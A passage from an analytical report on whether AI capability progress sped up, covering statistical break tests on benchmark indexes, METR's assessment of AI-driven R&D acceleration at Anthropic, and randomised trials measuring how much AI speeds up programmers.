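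The size of the change is much less certain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The analysis did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so it does not show whether the pace changed suddenly or gradually.

### Searching for the date

The BIC penalizes the break date as one ordinary parameter, but a program that tries thousands of dates has more chances to find a bend that fits the noise. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so the search amounts to far fewer than 5,000 independent attempts. Still, Epoch AI's margin of 3.4 is only slightly larger than the penalty for one parameter, and a stricter penalty for the search could remove most of it.

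The classic Chow test avoids the problem by requiring the analyst to name the date in advance. It compares one line with two separate lines:

$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_1 - \text{RSS}_2)/2}{\text{RSS}_2/(n-4)}.$$

A large $F$ means the second line removes a lot of error. When the break dates are unknown, *Phase spaces of phase spaces* (2026) points to Andrews' sup-Wald test, which accounts for the search over possible dates, and to the Bai–Perron procedure, which estimates several breaks together.

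*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how much the search matters. The benchmark tests how well AI models design and interpret AI research experiments while a separate AI agent writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn compute two measures from the same runs. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time a model and the best human expert need to reach the same score, and the performance multiplier compares their final scores.

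For each measure, Jaffe and Sherburn calculated $F$ at every release date with at least three models on each side, and kept the largest value. They then made 3,000 artificial series that had no break, by resampling the scatter around a single line, and repeated the whole search on each.

The compute multiplier's largest $F$ was 26.5, which fewer than one in 1,000 artificial series matched. Its doubling time fell from 14 months to 3 at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The performance multiplier's largest $F$ was 7.2, on the same date, but 12% of the artificial series had one at least that high, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line for that measure. If they had named the date in advance, a standard $F$-test on their 17 frontier models would have given a p-value of about 0.8% for the same 7.2. The 12% is higher because searching for the date with the largest $F$ makes a high value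 more likely to occur by chance.

A break near the end of a series is also hard to date, because the new line has few data points and is still close to the old one. If the ECI's slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the frontier is only 0.6 points above the old line after one month and 3.6 points above it after six months, while the usual scatter is 2.9 points. Both searches therefore left out dates close to either end of the series.

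In *TasteVal*, the estimated break fell on 11 December 2025 in only 48% of resampled datasets, and at the release of GPT-5.4 the following March in another 20%. Accounting for uncertainty about the date widens the 95% interval for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months. The finding also depends partly on the two newest models. Without them, 82% of resamples still showed a break, compared with at least 91% in every other variation Jaffe and Sherburn tried.

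### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader test, which judged curves by how well they predicted later results. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that asks models for working machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, with $t$ in years:

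| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One line | $a + bt$ | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning and other models |
| Line with at most one break | The BIC decides whether to add the break | Changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
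| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises at a rate that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

The test, called expanding-window validation, imitates a forecaster who learns as time passes. For the ECI, the program fitted every curve to results up to June 2024 and predicted all later results. It then added the next result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the first six months after each cutoff. Fitting the noise in old data doesn't improve a flexible curve's ranking, because the noise in new data will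 be different.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it followed any particular curve. Epoch AI also put the reasoning split on the list in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had been important, and validation cannot remove the advantage of that hindsight.

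A single line fit the WeirdML results best, but this is weak evidence of a steady pace. The index had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a test could easily miss a real change in pace.

### Two estimates for the same index

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, found that the ECI record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The first rate is more than double the second, whereas the earlier estimate was an increase of 90%.

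| | Earlier analysis | September 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Record models | 17, from December 2021 | 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning, from March 2023 |
| What separates the lines | A date, April 2024 | The type of model |
| Can the level jump? | No, the lines must meet | Yes |
| Slower pace, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster pace, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |

The two analyses differ mainly in their estimates of the slower, initial pace. The earlier analysis includes a steep climb from 104 points in December 2021 to 119 in March 2022, which raises its estimate of that pace. Scores from that period are very uncertain, and Epoch AI says leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

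The other difference is a jump, with the line for reasoning models already 4.7 points above the line for the others in September 2024. Two lines that must meet can't reproduce this jump, so it changes their estimated slopes or the break date instead.

The April 2024 date for the break does not necessarily rule out reasoning models as the cause, even though its 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the first one came out. The September 2026 analysis's faster line, extended backwards, crosses the slower one in early February 2024, so a jump in September 2024 could make a bent line appear to break months too early.

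There are also signs that non-reasoning models sped up before or alongside reasoning models. Their record score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. A straight line of 6 points a year averages over these two periods. The slow period may partly reflect measurement error, though, because it starts from GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130.

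### METR's doubling times

METR's estimates show how much the choice of start date and tasks can matter. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, it calculated the horizon's doubling time for several periods. The table lists these doubling times in days, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

| Models released | Old task suite | New task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
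| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while 89 days multiplies it by 17. Each figure assumes a constant pace within its period, so if the pace has been rising, a later start date gives a shorter doubling time. An analyst who starts the line where the chart seems to steepen is also searching for a break, without correcting for the search.

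The new suite left the long-run figure unchanged partly because the long series still uses the old estimates for models before GPT-4. GPT-4's lower estimate also barely changes the slope of that series, because GPT-4 is near the middle of it. In the series that starts in 2023, GPT-4 is at the beginning, so the same change makes the line steeper.

The horizons of GPT-4's March 2023 version and GPT-5 alone imply a doubling time of 187 days on the old suite and 148 days on the new one. About half of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower estimate on the new suite and half from GPT-5's higher one.

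Evidence for a recent break in the trend depends most on the newest models' time horizons, which are also the least reliable. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered these horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only a few days. Leaving out publicly available tasks has a larger effect, cutting Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7, and other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks is an even larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

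*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the individual task results. On the new suite alone, steady exponential growth fits about as well as accelerating growth. The steady fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A visible kink in the trend appears when the analysis adds older models. So the evidence that horizons began to grow faster comes mostly from comparing recent models with older ones, some of which METR has never tested on the new tasks.

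A policy that refers to a change of pace has to fix its baseline period. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps absorbing new data, a continuous acceleration raises the baseline too, and a break may never show up. For example, a pace of 14 ECI points a year is more than double a baseline of 6. If 14 becomes the new baseline, the pace has to reach 28 to count as another doubling.

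### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to study how quickly a test could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress. They generated AI models whose capability rose at a steady rate, then twice as fast from a chosen date, along with benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The test estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted a bent line to the frontier, and reported an acceleration if the second slope was steep enough relative to the first.

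The method detected the doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated, because fewer models showed the change.

The program detects accelerations quickly, but it also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm raises that probability only to 23%, even if the program never misses a doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

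In the real data, the same program found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep as before. Ho and colleagues had set the threshold for an acceleration at 2, so this break did not count as one. A slightly different set of benchmarks could have changed that result without any change in AI progress, which is the weakness of a fixed threshold.

### Rival explanations

Progress can look faster when companies release models more often, say every three months instead of every six, because each gain becomes public sooner. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a straight line between successive records and treating every day as an observation, so that periods with many releases got no extra weight. Its main conclusions held. A shorter wait between releases also brings progress forward only once, so it could not keep the slope steeper for nearly two years.

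A one-off jump also explains only part of the change, so the slope must have increased too. Suppose the first reasoning models had raised the ECI's level and progress had then continued at its old pace. The frontier would have reached about 148 points by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month, according to Epoch AI.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes a slower version of the jump. It treats capability as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying models and one for reasoning. It estimates that progress in the underlying models began to slow just after o1-preview came out, and that progress in reasoning would soon slow too. Without another breakthrough, overall capability would level off.

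That had not happened by November 2026, when the ECI record stood at 174. Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models gave about 168 for that month, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI changed its statistical model in November, but the record shows no sign of a plateau. Progress could still follow an S-curve that bends later, because the early part of an S-curve looks like any other acceleration.

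Some of the faster progress may also come from reasoning models using more computation for each answer. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum effort, a difference worth about three and a half months of progress on the benchmark's recent trend. Making the model think even longer between experiments multiplied its efficiency by another 1.38, although the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

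A single increase in computation per answer produces a one-time jump in performance. Extra computation could explain a steeper trend only if the amount per answer kept growing from one generation of models to the next. Epoch AI could not separate its effect from that of other changes in late 2024, because companies also began to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Comparing old and new models at equal cost per answer would help. But gains from extra computation count as much as any others for someone who wants to know what AI can now do.

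Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Developers have aimed much of their training at such tasks, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration concentrate on them. This explanation fits the data well, but a program can also score WeirdML's answers, and WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. If so, a task benefits only when it has a checkable answer and resembles what developers train for. The lack of early data would explain the WeirdML result equally well.

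There is good evidence that AI progress in mathematics and programming has been faster since 2024 than just before. This finding holds across different measures and ways of preparing the data, and the faster pace has lasted. The size of the speedup is uncertain, as is how much each cause contributed to it.

Evidence about other kinds of work is much more limited. METR found that time horizons also grew exponentially in several other fields, though their lengths differed between fields. Exponential growth alone does not show that the pace rose in 2024. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

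Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether hiding the score changes the trend. On four tasks, they withheld the scoring method and the practice data from two models released eight months apart. The compute multiplier fell to 40% of its usual value for the older model, Opus 4.5, and to 49% for the newer Opus 5.0. The newer model's lead was therefore about as large as before, which suggests that unclear goals lower performance without slowing its growth. But with only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the hidden score was still one a computer could calculate. Nobody has yet run a comparable test over several years on work whose quality only people can judge.

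## Finding the cause of a faster pace: the 2026 assessment of Anthropic

A statistical test can show that AI progress sped up without showing why, and some decisions depend on the cause. For example, the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Meeting it requires the pace of progress to double, and Cotra explains that the speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating AI research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

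The second condition exists because AI models that speed up the work of building better models may create feedback, with the better models speeding up the work again. A company that doubles its pace by buying more chips gets no such direct feedback. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What METR measured

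METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relevant to both conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included results for unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

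The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with many private benchmarks added. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers chance variation under one way of analysing the data. Under METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

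When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the wider comparison misleading. The choice of baseline could also contribute. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had already sped up in 2024, so March 2024 to October 2025 was mostly a fast period for the industry.

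These differences matter because the policy's limit is a factor of two. Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double in the public version of its August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and read only the public version, thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed too. The public AECI figures can't show whether the pace has doubled, because their interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two.

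### The evidence METR could not publish

METR is much less sure of the cause than of the pace. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks that other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because much of the evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation, given in an interview, appears in the published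 report only as a redacted factor other than AI.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the argument, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public is relying on METR's judgment, so its independence matters. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

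METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so mainly by helping human researchers.

### One doubling per company

After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When the ECI is broken down by company, the rough doubling of its pace in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. That change is visible in the public ECI without any internal models.

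Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with AI development. Nobody explained OpenAI's earlier speedup that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If reasoning models caused the first doubling in pace and AI assistance caused a second, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but according to nostalgebraist it isn't. Each company's pace has doubled once, so both doublings may have come from the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

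METR's figure for all developers, a factor of 1.4, fits this account fairly well. Multiplied by Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 1.85, it would make the frontier about 2.6 times as fast as before 2024, well short of four times. The calculation is rough because it mixes two indexes. Some increase is also consistent with the account, since nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic was slightly faster than OpenAI before their breaks and remains faster after them.

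Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. This timing weakens the objection, which holds only if there was a delay between Anthropic's first use of the method and its use on a large scale.

METR's conclusions address part of the objection. METR accepts that other factors influenced the start of the acceleration, and a new training method in late 2025 could be one of them. It claims that AI now sustains the pace, which could be true even if nostalgebraist is right about how the acceleration began. However, METR's reasons for believing this are redacted.

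### A jump or a steeper line

The scores of the public models alone could also reflect a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Mythos, the first in a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, scored 5.8 AECI points above the line through the company's earlier models. That is about five months of progress at the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the same line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public record can be read this way.

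The unreleased models are METR's main evidence that the faster pace is not just a one-time jump. If it were, later models should stay about six points above the old trend line. If the slope has nearly doubled, from about 15 points a year to 29, the gap above that line should grow by seven points every six months. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump, and notes that recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9.

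A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with several different lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data well. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the factor to 1.69, still below two. But dprkay suspects that the pace has changed again, from about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 to about twice by the autumn, and cautions that the error bars are large enough for all of this to be noise.

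METR's finding on training compute seems to be evidence against a jump caused by a larger model, since a larger model normally needs more compute. However, dprkay points out that the finding may be only that training compute did not start doubling faster, which would not rule out a one-off increase.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their work is only one of several inputs to progress.

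The first step separates software from hardware. Cotra treats a model's capability as depending on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers discover. Since the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. Let training compute grow at rate $g_c$ and efficiency at rate $g_s$. If overall progress becomes $m$ times as fast while $g_c$ stays the same, efficiency must grow $r$ times as fast, where

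$$m\,(g_c + g_s) = g_c + r\,g_s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = m + (m-1)\,\frac{g_c}{g_s}.$$

For a doubling, $r$ is 3 if compute and efficiency used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 if efficiency grew twice as fast as compute. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$ are equally important, and uses a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas:

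$$r = \sqrt{L \times C}.$$

Here $L$ and $C$ are multiples of what the old trend would have provided. If experiment compute stays on trend, $C$ is 1 and $L = r^2$, so the labour speed-up is between 4 and 9.

The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up is around tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. At that speed-up, each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because large teams don't divide up work perfectly.

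The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows the results of the first two steps for several values of $m$, under both assumptions about how fast efficiency used to grow.

| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Example | Efficiency gains | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's ratio for all developers, if AI caused all of it | 1.6–1.8 times as fast | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 1.7 | AECI, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
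| 1.9 | AECI, if AI caused all of it | 2.4–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 2.0 | The policy's threshold | 2.5–3.0 | 6.3–9.0 |

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it isn't evidence for that claim. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, close to the calculated tenfold. Such reports are weak evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but in fact it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still find it hard to judge their own speed.

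Thomas Kwa, also at METR, instead estimated the speed-up from what researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding. If code and other work have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, research output rises by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

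A stricter bottleneck would make coding help less valuable. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of thinking, even instant coding could at most double a researcher's output, by freeing the half of the day that coding used to take. Code output could also at most double, so Kwa argues that an eightfold increase rules out a bottleneck this strict. That argument holds only if the additional code is useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Developers in METR's trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for the same work when they used AI. Correcting for that alone would reduce Kwa's 2.8 to about 2.1.

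Kwa's central estimate of the labour speed-up is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. With slightly more weight on labour than Cotra uses, even the uncorrected estimate of 2.8 implies that efficiency gains come only about 1.8 times as fast. Cotra's first step converts that to an overall acceleration of 1.4 to 1.5. Kwa's estimate could be too low for October because it uses older data and leaves out any help AI gives with designing experiments or interpreting results. Still, a labour speed-up of ten requires AI to have become very useful outside coding.

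Experiment compute could close part of the gap. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the labour speed-up needed. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once such purchases are included. METR's confidence about *training* compute does not apply here, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

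Statistics alone can't divide the credit between AI and compute. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused whatever the chips added. But the policy distinguishes AI automation from faster growth in compute, so Anthropic would have to decide how to count an increase in compute that AI made worthwhile.

### Other companies

If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, companies with similar tools should show some effect too. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational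 investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are compatible if AI contributes a lot to each new model but mostly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress would then continue at the old rate, but would have slowed without AI. The October account is more useful for measuring pace because it refers to an index, while "a major factor" is not quantified.

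Google DeepMind may also have benefited less from AI. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. That would explain the contrast, but the estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement.

OpenAI's internal data are harder to reconcile with a large effect. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that they should reduce confidence in METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI roughly tenfold after July, and the amount of code per contributor rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. This would be expected if computing power limits research and faster coding mostly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. But the number of experiments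 doesn't measure whether each one became larger or better chosen, so progress could have sped up anyway.

Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how useful the models are to researchers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the length of tasks that AI completes inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

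### Observations that would separate the explanations

Pretraining loss could help to distinguish a new training method from a general speed-up in research. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, in response to OpenAI publishing its own. Loss falls over time at both companies, which is expected under every explanation. Telling the explanations apart requires checking whether loss for a given amount of training compute began to fall faster in late 2025.

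| Explanation | What later capability scores should do | What loss at a given training compute should do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training late | Follow a straight line at the new pace | Stay on the old trend |
| One larger model caused a jump | Run parallel to the old line, a fixed distance above it | Stay on the old trend |
| AI speeds up research generally | Rise faster still, unless AI's help stops growing | Fall faster than before |
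| Researchers have more compute for experiments | Speed up and slow down with that compute, after a delay | Fall faster than before |

We can't use loss to tell the last two explanations apart. We would need figures for experiment compute over time, or an experiment in which a company gives some research teams its newest model a few months before other teams. Comparing the teams' discoveries, rather than their code or their own impressions of speed, would directly measure AI's contribution.

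Loss can start falling faster well after the research behind it was done. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of an acceleration in the fall of OpenAI's pretraining loss that began around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then combined two years of accumulated research in one release, a model known as Spud. If so, the curve reflects when OpenAI used its discoveries rather than how quickly it made them. Companies could distinguish a backlog from faster research by recording the date of each discovery and testing it at a fixed amount of compute.

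## When people and developers respond to being measured

A randomised trial is the most direct way to learn how much AI speeds people up. Researchers allow AI for some tasks, forbid it for others and compare how long the tasks take. Such a trial needs people willing to work without AI, and METR found them increasingly hard to recruit during 2025.

### METR's two trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The trial estimated

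$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saves time. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

In METR's trial, the programmers wrote down each task before the coin flip, so AI could not alter the list afterward. This was an important safeguard because other measures of output can rise without any extra work being done. Long-winded code increases the number of lines, and splitting a large change into several small ones increases the number of finished changes. However, programmers who dislike working without AI can still alter the list of tasks before the flip.

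METR started a repeat in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the repeat include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up. METR (2026) also considers the new data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they submitted. More programmers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers were compensated less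 for the inconvenience.

The times also became harder to interpret because some programmers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. Someone who starts an agent and spends the next hour on another project has to decide how much of that hour to count toward the first task.

### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, which are the ones the programmer is tempted to withhold.

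| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 12.4 | −38% |
| Eight, with two of the four withheld | 16 | 11.6 | −28% |
| Six, with all four withheld | 12 | 10.8 | −10% |

The coin is fair in every row and each result is correct for the submitted tasks, so recruiting more programmers who behave this way would not remove the bias.

Abandoned tasks cause a second bias, this time in the comparison between work with and without AI. One programmer in the repeat finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour by hand and half take five, and AI halves both times. The trial should find a 50% saving. If people give up on half of the five-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average time for tasks completed without AI falls from 3 hours to 2.3, and the estimated saving drops to 36%.

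METR therefore thinks the repeat probably understates how much AI helped. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate by how much. Across the whole sample, AI cut the time spent on tasks by about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the programmer who benefited most, it was about 25%. TFD gets a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the data is missing and resembles these high values. It chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not offer the figure as a best guess. But the withheld tasks may have had larger savings than any in the sample, and no reanalysis can recover them.

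Some of the difference between the two trials may also be unrelated to improvements in AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if the effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, another trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, without any progress in AI. The first trial's narrower interval covers only chance variation within that trial. AI probably sped up these programmers by late 2025, given their own accounts and the direction of the selection, but the size of the effect is unknown.

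### Other ways to measure AI's contribution

METR lists six alternatives to its original design.

| Design | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may follow the rules | Heavy users of AI may still refuse |
| Each person uses AI for every task or for none | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
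| The same fixed task for everyone | Participants can't choose their tasks | The task may not resemble their usual work |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and nobody has to give up AI | People misjudge their own speed |
| Records of ordinary work | A lot of data on real projects | People and firms choose whether to use AI |
| Tests of AI agents on their own | Easy to repeat | No direct measurement of people's productivity |

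METR has since run a pilot with a fixed task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for training AI models, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compares two AI models on one task, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

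METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the questions were about the value of the work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. Selection is a problem here too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

People choose different tasks when they have AI, which helps to explain why speed rises more than value. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer still writes four documents but makes eight changes. The original work would now take six hours, a speedup of 33%. The new work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 50%. If the value of a day is the square root of documents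 times changes, it rises by 41%.

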